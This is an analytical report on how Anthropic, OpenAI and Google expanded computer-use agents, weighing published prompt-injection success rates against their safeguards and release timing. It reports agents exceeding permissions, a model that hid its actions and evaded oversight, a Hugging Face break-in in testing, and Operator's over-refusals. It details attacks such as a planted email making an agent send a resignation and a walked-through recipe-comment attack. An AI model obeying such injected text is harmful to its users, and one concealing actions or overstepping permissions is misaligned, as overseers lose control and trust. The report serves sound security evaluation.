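The testers used an adaptive automated attacker that tried and combined many injection techniques known to work. It had 100 attempts in each test environment. The company ran it against four models, first without safeguards, then with the safeguards from the original launch, and finally with the improved ones.

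| Model | No added safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The 11.2% figure from August and the 1.4% figure for Opus 4.5 from November came from different tests. The August test used a fixed collection of 123 cases and the November test used an attacker that adapted, so the difference could come from the test as well as the product. The November results allow a fairer comparison because Anthropic also tested the old safeguards against the new attacker. Between the old safeguards and the new ones, the rate fell from 7.6% to 1.4% for Opus 4.5 and from 10.7% to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.

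Most of the improvement came from the safeguards, which cut Sonnet 4's rate by about four fifths. Replacing Sonnet 4 with the much newer Opus 4.5 only reduced the rate from 2.0% to 1.4%. Anthropic had improved its classifiers and how the extension steers Claude after they detect an attack. It had also trained its models on simulated web pages containing injections, rewarding them for refusing, and its security staff kept looking for new attacks by hand.

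The original safeguards more than halved the attack success rate in August's test, but against the adaptive attacker in November's test they cut it by less than a quarter for the two Sonnet models and by less than a tenth for Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The August test may therefore have overstated their effectiveness, and the people who joined in September may have had less protection than the published figures indicated.

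The 1.4% is the success rate per attack, so an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 76% of the time. That chance would be lower if the successes cluster in a few environments where Claude is easy to fool. Anthropic did not publish the share of environments in which at least one attack worked, although that figure would be more useful to someone facing a persistent attacker.

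The 1.4% attack success rate also did not apply to every user. Users could now choose their model, and those who stayed with Haiku 4.5 faced a rate of 2.4%, the highest of the four models. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk.

The same update let users schedule recurring tasks and approve a plan once for Claude to carry out without asking again. The attack success rate had fallen, but users now had fewer chances to catch the attacks that got through.

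On 18 December Anthropic extended the beta to all paying customers, including those on the cheaper Pro plan and the Team and Enterprise plans for organisations. It cited "months of real-world testing" but gave no new figures and did not describe what the testing had found. The November results were less than four weeks old, so they may well have justified this step too. Administrators could turn the extension off for their organisation or restrict it to certain websites.

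The published tests covered malicious content that Claude reads on the web. VPN Central's *Claude Chrome extension flaw lets malicious add-ons hijack AI actions* reports that the security firm LayerX later showed an attack could also come from another browser extension, which needed no special permissions to instruct Claude to act in the user's accounts.

### Control of the whole desktop

Anthropic introduced desktop control on 23 March 2026 as a research preview for Pro and Max subscribers. It worked in Cowork and in Claude Code, the company's assistant for programmers. At first it required a Mac. Windows users got it on 3 April, according to The Decoder's *Claude Code and Cowork now let Anthropic's AI take control* (2026).

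Part of the technology came from Vercept, a start-up that Anthropic had bought. Vercept co-founder Kiana Ehsani said her team shipped its first product less than four weeks after joining. This does not show how long anyone tested the feature, because the team could have brought finished work with it.

In Cowork, Claude usually tries a connector first, then the browser, then the screen. For a monthly report, it can collect the team's messages through a Slack connector and look up sales in the browser, on an internal website that has no connector. If the costs are in an old accounting program that runs only on the desktop, Claude has to open it and click through it. Anthropic explains that this order is faster and more reliable, and it also limits data exposure, because Claude sees fewer unrelated windows if it rarely uses the screen.

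But the order is a preference, and when the first two methods are unavailable, Claude falls back on screen control, which has the fewest barriers. Cowork runs Claude's code in an isolated environment and checks its operations on files, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* warns that neither protection covers screen control. Menow's *Claude peut cliquer dans vos logiciels* points out that connecting a folder as read-only protects its files less well when Claude works through the screen, because an approved program may be able to open files anywhere on the machine.

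For the desktop, Anthropic added a safeguard that scans the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally, for signs of prompt injection. This could catch an attack whose wording gets past a text filter. Anthropic's *Put Claude to work on your computer* (2026) announced the scanning but did not report how often it works or the overall attack success rate for the desktop.

Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.6, one of the underlying models, and advertised it as an upgrade in computer use among other skills. Neowin's *Claude Sonnet 4.6 is here with a 1 million token context window* reported the company's claim that the model resisted prompt injection about as well as the larger Opus 4.6, whose system card also contained attack results. Such tests are relevant, but an assistant's safety on someone's own Mac also depends on the permissions, filters and open windows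 there.

Anthropic said it was sharing the feature early to learn where it worked and where it fell short. It had given a similar reason in October 2024, but the model was much weaker then and programmers chose which computer to give it, whereas now Claude was working on subscribers' everyday machines. The Decoder noted that full desktop control exposed far more to attack than control of a browser, and called it an open question whether the feature could become reliable and secure enough for real work.

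The feature also worked with Dispatch, which lets users assign tasks to Claude from a phone. Anthropic suggested having Claude prepare a morning briefing on the user's home computer while the user was on a train. Anthropic's safety guidance tells users to monitor what Claude does, which is hard to do from a train.

### What Anthropic tells users to keep away from Claude

Anthropic advises users not to use desktop control for banking, medical or legal matters, in government apps, or in any app that contains other people's personal information. Its Cowork guide also suggests blocking dating apps.

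Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* recommends a separate Chrome profile that is not signed in to sensitive accounts. It also warns against using Claude in work accounts that contain sensitive company data. Users remain responsible for everything Claude does for them, including the messages it sends and the purchases it makes.

Taken literally, this advice rules out most email, since nearly every inbox contains other people's personal information and a company account usually contains sensitive company data. Yet Anthropic wrote in its announcement of the Chrome pilot that its own staff had benefited from using Claude to draft email replies, schedule meetings and handle expense reports.

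Anthropic's warnings about sensitive data apply to letting Claude work through screens and websites, where it can encounter text written by strangers or press the wrong button. Anthropic does allow Claude to handle such data in other ways. In November 2026 it began offering US subscribers a beta called Personal Finance, which links bank and investment accounts to Claude, according to Anthropic's *Release notes*.

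### Looser defaults and a business release

By November 2026, Claude in Chrome was available on every paid plan. The version of its side panel that runs Cowork now approved actions automatically by default. Claude checked each action for risk and hidden instructions, carried out those it considered low-risk, and blocked the others or stopped to ask. Users who wanted to review every action had to change the setting. Anthropic had also stopped blocking financial sites, and Claude instead asked permission before opening one.

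Anthropic claimed an attack success rate below 0.08% for the extension with Opus 4.8, in an internal test that combined known attack techniques. The rate reported in November 2025 was 1.4%, more than 17 times as high, but the comparison is uncertain because the tests may have differed and the help page does not give the number of attempts. Relaxing confirmations could be sensible after an improvement that large, especially if people had been approving requests without reading them. It also makes users depend more on Claude's judgement when a new kind of attack appears.

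Anthropic also changed programmers' access on 19 August 2026, when it took its computer use tool out of beta and introduced a separate tool for controlling browsers. The notice in the *Claude Platform release notes* explains the technical changes but includes no figures on attacks.

Businesses got desktop control on 20 November 2026, eight months after individual subscribers. Faisal (2026) reported in *Anthropic Brings Claude Computer Use to Business Plans* that the feature is a beta, is off by default, and can be turned on only by an owner of the organisation's account. Aubard (2026), in *Claude peut cliquer dans les applications du salarié*, described separate settings for the company, the employee and the applications. A company can limit Claude to a list of approved programs, and each employee must still approve the ones Claude asks to use. Menow warns that changes to the settings take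 time to reach every machine, so an administrator who withdraws access should check that it has ended.

These controls make the business release more cautious than the consumer one. Individual subscribers, who have no IT department to decide which programs are safe, were the first to use the feature.

### Which steps followed a published measurement

In August 2025 Anthropic said it would expand access gradually as it developed stronger safety measures and gained confidence from the preview. Its announcements and release notes support this account for some steps in the expansion but give no reason for others.

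| Date | Step | Attack success rate published with it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2024 | Computer use for programmers | None |
| 26 August 2025 | Chrome extension for 1,000 Max subscribers | 11.2%, down from 23.6% without safeguards |
| 16 September 2025 | 10,000 Max subscribers | None |
| 29 September 2025 | Rest of the Max waitlist | None |
| 24 November 2025 | All Max subscribers | 1.4% with Opus 4.5, down from 7.6% with the original safeguards |
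| 18 December 2025 | All paid plans | None |
| 23 March 2026 | Desktop control on Macs for Pro and Max subscribers | None |
| 19 August 2026 | Programmers' tool leaves beta | None |

The clearest case of test results informing a release is November 2025, when Anthropic measured an improvement, published it and said that it had influenced the decision. Anthropic also published figures with the August release, though that was the start of the pilot. November's results can reasonably support the December expansion, but they came too late to support the September expansions, the first of which multiplied the number of users by ten. It is fair to call 10,000 people from a waitlist a limited preview, but the preview grew before the public had any evidence that the safeguards had improved.

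Desktop control is harder to justify by measured improvement. It gave Claude access to much more of the user's computer, and the published browser results did not cover programs outside the browser. Anthropic may have tested desktop control internally and been satisfied with the results, but customers could not consider unpublished results when deciding whether to turn the feature on.

Anthropic also never announced a pass mark. "Much closer to zero" could describe 5% or 0.1%, and the company did not say before November what rate would justify opening the extension to every Max subscriber. The 1.4% result was a large improvement, but outsiders cannot tell whether 4% would have delayed the release.

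## OpenAI: from Operator to agents that run all day

OpenAI released its first computer-use agent, Operator, on 23 January 2025, three months after Anthropic's release. OpenAI had reportedly delayed Operator because of concerns about prompt injection. Anthropic had not published an attack success rate with its release. OpenAI published one for Operator, along with a count of the mistakes it made when nobody was attacking it.

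Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's servers, so a wrong click could not delete a file on the user's laptop, but it could send an email or place an order from any account the user had signed in to. OpenAI called Operator a research preview and gave access first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States, then from February to users in other countries, including the UK, India and Japan. Operator completed 38.1% of tasks on the OSWorld benchmark, compared with Claude's best score of 22.0% the previous October.

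### Thirteen mistakes in a hundred tasks

To see how often Operator went wrong on its own, OpenAI gave a version without safeguards 100 requests of the kind it expected from users, such as purchases and email management. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) reports 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. In the other five, which were hard to reverse or possibly severe, Operator sent an email to the wrong person, twice removed labels from emails in bulk, put the wrong date on a reminder to take medication, and ordered the wrong food.

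With a sample of only a hundred tasks, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 21% for the error rate and about 2% to 11% for the rate of hard-to-reverse errors. Even at 2%, someone who gave this version five tasks a day would encounter a hard-to-reverse error about once every ten days.

Operator was also bad at copying long codes. It tended to read them off the screenshot and type them out instead of copying and pasting. In a test involving biology tools, it found the right page in a gene database in all ten attempts but never correctly reported the first 60 letters of the sequence. It could misread an account number in the same way, and few people would spot one wrong digit when asked to approve a payment.

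OpenAI's main remedy was to train Operator to ask for confirmation before completing any action that affected the outside world. On 607 tasks covering 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked in 92% of the cases where it should have.

OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from mistakes by about 90%. That is plausible only if users catch nearly every mistake they are asked to confirm. Suppose Operator asks before 92% of the 13 errors. If the user catches all of those, about one error gets through, but if the user catches half, about seven do. The 607 tasks tested whether Operator asked for confirmation, but not whether users would read the request. OpenAI also gave no figure for unnecessary requests, which matter because people who see many of them get used to clicking "yes".

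OpenAI barred Operator from trading stocks and trained it to decline bank transactions and high-stakes decisions, which it did in 94% of a set of artificial test cases. This caution also led it to refuse harmless requests. On a test of whether models wrongly refuse acceptable questions, Operator passed 55% of the time, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, the model it was built on. Refusing too much seems better than refusing too little in a first release to a small group, because a developer can loosen the restrictions later but can't take back a payment the agent has already made.

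### Why email needed a watcher

OpenAI did not consider confirmations sufficient on certain websites, such as email, where Operator might share sensitive information by accident. On these sites, OpenAI used "watch mode", which required the user to supervise. If the user became inactive or left the page, Operator paused until they came back.

Watch mode adds protection when Operator fails to request confirmation. Operator requests it only if the model identifies a step as important, and in the test it missed about 8% of important steps. A prompt injection may make the model even less likely to request confirmation. A program, however, can check which site is open and whether the user is active without relying on the model's judgement. OpenAI listed watch mode as a safeguard against both injections and mistakes when it moved Operator to its newer o3 model in May 2025.

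Watch mode relies on user activity, which is a poor measure of attention. A person can keep the page open, move the mouse now and then, and still miss the agent picking the wrong recipient. Watch mode also makes the assistant much less useful, because constantly supervising it while it answers email saves little time. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to replace watch mode.

### Operator under attack

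OpenAI's staff first attacked Operator without safeguards. The company then added some safeguards and brought in outside red-teamers from 20 countries. Because Operator had access to the live internet, OpenAI advised the red-teamers to avoid tasks that could do real damage, and some built mock websites and emails for their attacks instead. OpenAI conceded that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as a reason to start with a limited preview.

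OpenAI tested Operator on 31 prompt-injection scenarios. Operator was susceptible 62% of the time with no defences, 47% with written instructions added, and 23% in the final model, which OpenAI had made more robust. Every scenario had worked against some earlier version of the model, so the set was harder than the ordinary web, but it was probably easier than what a determined attacker would devise after studying the finished product. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and judged only one truly concerning.

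A separate monitor, which watches the screen while Operator works and pauses it if something looks like an injection, caught that one. It caught 99% of 77 attempts collected from red-teaming, missing one borderline case that had not worked on Operator. OpenAI also reported 90% precision, meaning nine in ten of the monitor's alarms were justified.

Precision depends heavily on how common attacks are in the test. On ordinary use, the monitor flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300. If one screen in 10,000 contained an attack, users would see about 34 false alarms for every real one. A task that takes 50 screens would have about a 15% chance of at least one needless pause, assuming the false alarms are independent. Those pauses are tolerable for the sake of catching attacks, but people who have seen 30 false alarms may not take the next warning seriously.

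After one red-teaming session turned up new attacks, OpenAI raised the share of attacks the monitor caught from 79% to 99% in a day. This speed is an advantage over retraining the main model. But the monitor had been missing about one attack in five shortly before, and the 99% figure describes attacks OpenAI already knew about.

Within a month of the release, Willison (2025) described a new attack that sent Operator to the user's account on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Operator copied the private email address stored there and leaked it through a text box. The user was already signed in because Operator kept sign-ins between sessions unless someone erased them. Running the browser on OpenAI's servers didn't protect against this attack, since the attacker wanted information from the account and didn't need access to the user's laptop.

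### ChatGPT agent: more tools and mixed results

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's abilities. Operator closed at the end of August. The new agent had a browser it operated by sight, a second browser that read text, a terminal for running code, and connectors to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) warned that a prompt injection could do more harm than before because the agent had more tools at once, and it listed the wider group of users as another new risk.

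OpenAI compared the agent with both versions of Operator on attacks through the visual browser. It reported the share of attacks each model resisted, whereas the table shows the share that succeeded.

| Attack | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on the screen | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Theft of data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
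| Theft of data the agent must first fetch | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was much better than the latest Operator at ignoring irrelevant instructions, but slightly to clearly worse at resisting data theft. OpenAI did not say how many attacks it used, so the difference between 20% and 22% could be chance. The increase from 25% to 33% is harder to dismiss, particularly because the new agent could reach more data. ChatGPT agent also refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator.

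These figures are for the model alone, without monitors, confirmations or watch mode. The complete product was surely safer, but OpenAI published no success rate for it. A month later, Anthropic published one for its Chrome extension with safeguards on, but the two companies used different attacks, so their numbers cannot be compared directly.

OpenAI compensated for the model's weakness by limiting what a successful attack could reach. It switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent so that attackers could not use an injection to steal old conversations. It restricted the terminal to downloading images, certain datasets and related information, which made it hard to send stolen data out that way. These two limits follow the logic of Willison's trifecta. Once the agent entered a sensitive account such as email or banking through the visual browser, watch mode stayed on for the rest of the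 task. OpenAI described the three restrictions as launch settings that it might revisit.

The results were more encouraging for mistakes made without an attacker involved. ChatGPT agent asked for confirmation 91% of the time when it should have, about the same as Operator, and OpenAI believed the true figure was higher because of flaws in the test. For the actions that matter most, it asked 100% of the time before financial transactions and changes to who can see a document, and 99.9% of the time before high-stakes messages. Separating critical steps from the rest improves on the Operator test, where the average could hide a missed confirmation before a bulk deletion.

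OpenAI's check for accidental data exposure was much less extensive. Its staff manually ran eight tasks in which the agent might easily share something private, and it passed them all. An agent that failed almost a third of such tasks would still have a 5% chance of passing eight in a row. The system card also doesn't include a repeat of the 100-task test, so readers can't tell whether ordinary mistakes had become rarer since January.

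### Atlas and the automated attacker

In October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in. Its agent mode works inside the user's own browser, with the accounts signed in there. Operator and ChatGPT agent had used a remote browser.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The company compared it to scams aimed at people, which also persist. It hoped to make attacks harder and more expensive, and to find new ones before criminals did.

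For that purpose OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which plays out how the agent would respond and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection and repeats the process several times before settling on a final version. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, then makes the attacker better at producing injections that work.

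In one of the attacks it discovered, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office message, the agent found the email, took its instructions as genuine and sent the user's resignation instead.

OpenAI says the attacker can lead an agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human red-teaming or outside reports. The company used the results to train a new version of the agent, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and sent the update to all Atlas users. The internal attacker has a large advantage over a criminal because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI does not show outsiders. OpenAI had found and fixed a class of attacks, but it published no attack success rate from before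 or after the update, so readers could not tell how many attacks of other kinds still worked.

In March 2026 OpenAI added a bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. Outside security researchers had already reported an attack on ChatGPT in 2025, which OpenAI's *Designing agents to resist prompt injection* describes. The attack used text stating that the assistant had full authorisation to retrieve employee profiles and instructing it to submit a name and address to a "compliance validation system". It worked in half of the tests when the user asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails about a new-employee process. A filter would have trouble catching such a message because the message reads like routine office correspondence and fits the user's request.

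Prompt injection remained a problem in later models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. The second result is more relevant to computer-use agents, since almost everything they read is outside content. In the same month, August 2026, OpenAI removed ChatGPT agent from ChatGPT and referred its users to ChatGPT Work, a newer product, and to a separate cloud browser.

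In December, OpenAI advised Atlas users to keep the agent signed out of accounts it did not need, read confirmations carefully and give it narrow tasks. It warned against requests like "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because wide latitude makes it easier for hidden instructions to influence the agent.

### Dots: a standing assignment

Nine months later OpenAI began selling agents with wide latitude. It launched Dots at its developer conference in San Francisco on 29 September 2026, to compete with Meta's Muse. A user gives a Dot a goal or a continuing responsibility, and it keeps working between conversations. Each Dot has its own cloud computer and browser and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. *OpenAI's Dots explained*, in The Indian Express, noted that the agents stumbled a few times during the live demonstration.

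Access was narrower than the publicity suggested. Pro and Business Premium subscribers in eligible countries could use one Dot for no extra charge. Enterprise, education and healthcare customers could try a beta if their administrator enabled it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI launches Dots, its always-on AI agents that are always watching* found no announced plan for a wider release.

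The cloud computer keeps a Dot's mistakes away from the user's own machine, much as Operator's remote browser did. But Engadget's *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents* reports that users can also connect a Dot to their PC and let it take control there. The cloud computer also doesn't protect the accounts a Dot signs in to. OpenAI lets a Dot use saved passwords without showing them to the model, so a prompt injection can't make the model reveal them, but it could still make a Dot misuse an account after signing in.

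Watch mode would make little sense for an agent that works all night, and OpenAI relied on other limits. When a Dot has no assignment, it looks through connected apps for ways to help, using read-only tools that don't let it send messages, change anything in an app or control a browser. One tester's Dot noticed that he had forgotten to send an invoice, prepared it, and sent it after he approved.

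The read-only phase illustrates Meta's Rule of Two. The Dot reads untrusted text and private data but cannot act, so at that moment it cannot carry out instructions injected through an email. The danger comes in the next phase, when the Dot proposes an action based on what it read. OpenAI puts a separate check in between and always requires approval for purchases. Its *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) also describes custom rules that let users set their own limits.

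Dots also carry context between channels, so a project begun in ChatGPT can continue in Slack. OpenAI had launched ChatGPT agent without memory because attackers might use prompt injection to steal data from that memory. Carrying context between channels brings that risk back, but OpenAI could hardly have left this feature out, since continuity is most of the appeal of a permanent assistant.

OpenAI tested what happens when a Dot's permissions change partway through a series of tasks. Mint's *OpenAI's Dots can act on your behalf* reports some violations of moderate severity, in which the agent went beyond what it was allowed to do, but no severe breaches or data theft. Red-teamers also found that Dots needed to get better at handling sensitive disclosures and asking for confirmation. OpenAI had been testing for these faults since Operator, and a Dot has far more opportunities to commit them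 because nobody is expected to be watching.

### The model OpenAI held back

The day before launching Dots, OpenAI delayed its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Internal tests had found that the model did not consistently disclose its actions and could sometimes evade human oversight, according to Reuters reporting cited in Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils 'Dots' AI agents just a day after delaying model*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's safety bar. TechSpot reported her explanation that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised actions.

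Dots ran on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released. Chief executive Sam Altman said Dots had been "safety tested" and called GPT-6 Astra the OpenAI model that most closely follows human directions. Releasing Dots was therefore consistent with withholding a model that had failed its tests, because OpenAI built Dots on an older model that it trusted more.

The delay is nevertheless weak evidence about whether Dots were ready. GPT-6 Astra may follow directions well in a ten-minute conversation where a person reads each answer, but a Dot runs for weeks with access to someone's mail and files. Its user can inspect its computer, but Dots are meant to make that unnecessary, so the user learns what it has done largely from its own messages. Concealment, the fault reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, would be especially dangerous in that setting. Persistence is harder to address because customers want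 it, and a Dot that gives up at the first error message is useless. But persistence becomes dangerous when a Dot treats a missing permission as just another obstacle, and useful and dangerous persistence can look alike until the Dot encounters a permission it lacks.

In July and September 2026, OpenAI disclosed unauthorised actions by its agents, including a break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face. These actions occurred in training and internal tests, not in consumer products, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*.

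OpenAI later cited GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of how it paces its releases. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes three stages: research in sealed-off environments, use by employees for practical work, and release to customers. A model needs a safety review to advance, and at each stage OpenAI judges the model together with its safeguards and the access it will have. The company says the stricter requirements slow its releases. The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra supports this, although the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the next generation of the model, appeared only seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra.

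### Computer use in healthcare

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI promoted computer use for healthcare, a field in which Anthropic tells its own users not to use desktop control. When a doctor recommends an MRI scan, a staff member often has to find the relevant details in the patient's record and type them into an insurer's website. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026) proposes that an agent do this and also help with referrals, discharge planning and contact with patients between visits. Healthcare organisations, programmers and individual clinicians could use the feature immediately. Organisations can decide which steps need approval and keep a log of what the agent does.

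With the announcement, OpenAI published its own results on its models' performance, safety and cost in clinical and administrative workflows. Even a very good safety score would leave some risk at a hospital's scale. If one task in a hundred ended unsafely, a hospital running 200 such tasks a day would see about two unsafe results daily.

A larger uncertainty is that the tasks in such a test may not resemble a hospital's own. OpenAI both sells the agent and reports the results, and a developer that chooses its own test tasks can unintentionally leave out awkward ones. Real clinics have old software, duplicate patient records and half-completed forms. "Safe" is also a weaker standard than "correct". An agent that leaves an authorisation request unfinished may have done nothing unsafe, but if nobody notices, the patient still waits for the scan.

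An independent hospital could settle much of this by running the agent on its own past cases and comparing the results with what its staff had entered. It would need to check dates and identification numbers especially carefully. Operator's misdated medication reminder was one of only five hard-to-reverse errors in OpenAI's first test, and a reviewer who checked only that the reminder existed would have missed the mistake.

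## Google: a few apps first, then the whole desktop

Google opened its first browser agent to trusted testers in December 2024 and released desktop control for the Mac on 19 November 2026, almost eight months after Anthropic did. In between, it gave programmers a model that can click and type, designed new defences for its Chrome browser, and let its assistant Gemini operate a few apps on a few phones. The phone release had the tightest limits, and Google chose which apps Gemini could operate, a choice it leaves to the user on the Mac.

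### From Mariner to a model for programmers

Project Mariner, a research prototype from Google DeepMind, was a Chrome extension that shopped, filled in forms and looked things up while the user watched and could step in. By May 2025 Google had extended it to US subscribers on AI Ultra, its most expensive plan. Google shut Mariner down on 4 May 2026, after building similar abilities into several other products.

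Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) announced a preview of the underlying technology for programmers on 7 October 2025. Versions of the model already powered Mariner and some Google search features. Google's own teams used it to test software interfaces, and early-access customers had tried it for personal assistants and office workflows. Interface testing suits an unreliable agent because a wrong click usually affects only a test copy of the program.

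The model worked best in browsers and showed promise on phones, but Google DeepMind described it as "not yet optimized" for controlling a desktop. Google may therefore have moved slowly to the desktop as much because of its models' limits as out of caution.

A safety service outside the model checked each proposed action for steps such as damaging a system, controlling a medical device or getting past a CAPTCHA, the puzzle a website uses to keep bots out. Programmers could add their own rules about when the agent must refuse or ask. Google urged them to test their products thoroughly before launch, and they had to do much of the work themselves because only they knew which accounts and files their agent would reach.

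### A checker that never reads the page

In Chrome, Google builds the whole product, and the agent works in a browser where people are signed in to their accounts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) set out the defences in December 2025, before the agent's general release. Google Cloud describes the same defences as part of "auto browse", the Chrome feature that carries out tasks on websites.

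A model called the planner reads web pages and chooses the next action. Parker considers the planner inherently vulnerable to prompt injection because strangers wrote much of what it reads. Google trains it on known attacks and tells it to prioritize the user's instructions far above anything on the page, but assumes that some attacks will still work.

Chrome passes each planned action to a separate model, the User Alignment Critic, before carrying it out. The critic receives a description of the action but none of the raw page content. It checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can only approve or reject it. After a rejection, the planner receives feedback and tries another plan. If it keeps failing, it can hand the task back to the user.

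The main advantage of this design is that hidden text on a page cannot reach the critic directly, but the critic also has little information for judging an action. "Click a button on this shop's website" may fit the user's goal even if the button is the wrong one. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context but argues that its task is also simpler.

Parker also claims only that a web page cannot poison the critic *directly*. The planner still writes the action that the critic reviews, so an attacker who controls the planner might get it to propose a harmful step that looks harmless.

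The other main defence limits which websites the agent may use. Browsers already keep websites apart, so a page on one site cannot read the user's email on another. An agent that moves between sites can carry data from one to the other. For each task, Chrome's full design keeps two lists of origins (roughly, websites). The agent may read sites on one list, and may read, click and type on sites on the other.

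A separate check, which also isn't given untrusted page content, tests whether a site is relevant to the task before adding it. If a frame on the page contains an advert from an unrelated site, Chrome does not show the advert to the model.

Google started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could click and type. Parker said it was hard to get the balance right before seeing how the limits affected people's tasks. He did not say how this version treated sites that the agent only needed to read. Either Chrome left reading unrestricted, which would let more hostile text reach the planner, or it put those sites on the same list as the sites where the agent could act, which would let the agent type on them too.

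### One attack, step by step

Suppose a user asks the agent to find the ingredients for a recipe and put them in an online supermarket basket. A comment under the recipe contains an instruction to open the user's webmail, copy the latest password-reset link and post it as a reply. The attack would meet these defences in turn:

1. A classifier checks the page for prompt injection while the planner is working. If it recognises the comment as an attack, Chrome takes no action based on it. Parker admits that the classifier cannot catch everything, so suppose it misses this one.
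2. The planner may ignore the comment, because Google has trained it to favour the user's request. Suppose it obeys and proposes opening the webmail site.
3. The webmail site is not on the list for this task. A version of the critic checks whether a mail site is relevant to buying ingredients and should refuse. The agent never opens the mailbox, so it has nothing to steal.

The attack gets further if the user also asked the agent to email the shopping list to a partner. Webmail is then relevant to the task, so the agent can open the mailbox and read the reset link. But in the full design, the agent could not leak the link by posting a reply on the recipe site, because the task only requires reading there. It also could not hide the link in a web address it generates, because a fixed rule limits those addresses to ones that are already public.

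That leaves email, where the critic might detect that the message is going to someone other than the partner. If it does not, the agent should ask the user before sending. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" before such actions, so this protection can fail. It also works only if the user reads the recipient's address.

A less ambitious attack might be more likely to succeed. Suppose a product review on the supermarket's site contains a hidden instruction to choose the most expensive brand of olive oil. The assistant stays on sites it needs for the task, and adding olive oil to the basket looks like ordinary shopping, so the critic is unlikely to block it. The user's last chance to notice is when checking the basket before paying. Each victim would lose little, but a dishonest seller could repeat the trick on thousands of shoppers.

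Layers help most when they fail for different reasons. If the classifier missed one attack in ten, the critic approved one harmful action in ten, and their failures were independent, one attack in a hundred would get past both. Their failures are probably correlated, though, because an instruction that resembles the user's own request is harder for both to detect.

Chrome also asks the user for confirmation before the agent enters certain sensitive sites, such as those for banking or medical records. It uses a fixed list to decide when to ask, so hidden text can't prevent the request. It asks again before using a saved password, which the model never sees directly. These pauses can also help users catch ordinary mistakes, which the critic is less useful for. The critic may reject a detour to an unrelated site but miss an order for ten cartons of milk instead of one, because the order still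 fits the task of buying groceries.

### Food and rides on a few phones

On 25 February 2026 Google announced that Gemini would be able to operate phone apps through their screens. Google already had a more controlled method, AppFunctions, in which developers declare what an assistant may do in their app, much as they do with Apple's App Intents. Screen control was for apps without such an integration. McCullough (2026) wrote in *The Intelligent OS* that Google was starting with an early preview to get feedback while it refined the system.

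The feature came first to Samsung's Galaxy S26 phones in the United States and South Korea. Google's Pixel 10 phones got it in the United States within the same month, according to Android Central's *Gemini on the Pixel 10 can now handle tasks*. Users had to be adults with a personal Google account, and the feature worked only in English, even in South Korea.

These conditions mainly limit how many people a fault can affect. They also give Google fewer phone models and app versions to test, and the ban on work and school accounts keeps the feature from reaching some employers' data. They don't make an individual task safer, because a user's chance of getting a wrong order doesn't depend on how many other people have the feature.

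The limit on apps does more to protect each user. Google let Gemini control only selected apps for food delivery, groceries and rides. At launch the US list included Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Grubhub, Uber Eats and Starbucks, according to Android Central's *Google just gave Gemini the power to control apps*. A mistake in one of these apps might send an order to the wrong address, but it cannot empty a bank account or delete a mailbox.

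A short list of apps also makes thorough testing practical. If testers run 300 tasks in one app without a harmful action, they can be 95% confident that the true rate of harmful actions in that app is below about 1%. Testing ten apps this way takes 3,000 runs, and testing a thousand takes 300,000. Testers also have to repeat some runs whenever an app changes its screens.

Food and ride apps still contain home addresses, payment cards and text from strangers. Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps* warns that hidden instructions could make Gemini place an order, change the delivery address or send messages through an app's chat. An attacker could attempt any of these through a restaurant description, without Gemini leaving the permitted app.

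Gemini works on a virtual phone, a separate simulated screen on the user's own device. The user can keep using the real screen, and a message that pops up there will not make Gemini tap the wrong thing. The separation should also prevent some accidental data exposure. According to Android Authority, Google says Gemini cannot access content from other apps on the screen.

But the virtual phone uses the person's real accounts, so if Gemini orders a ride by mistake, a real driver sets off. The isolated virtual machine that Google recommends to programmers can start with no accounts, but Gemini needs an account to order food through an app.

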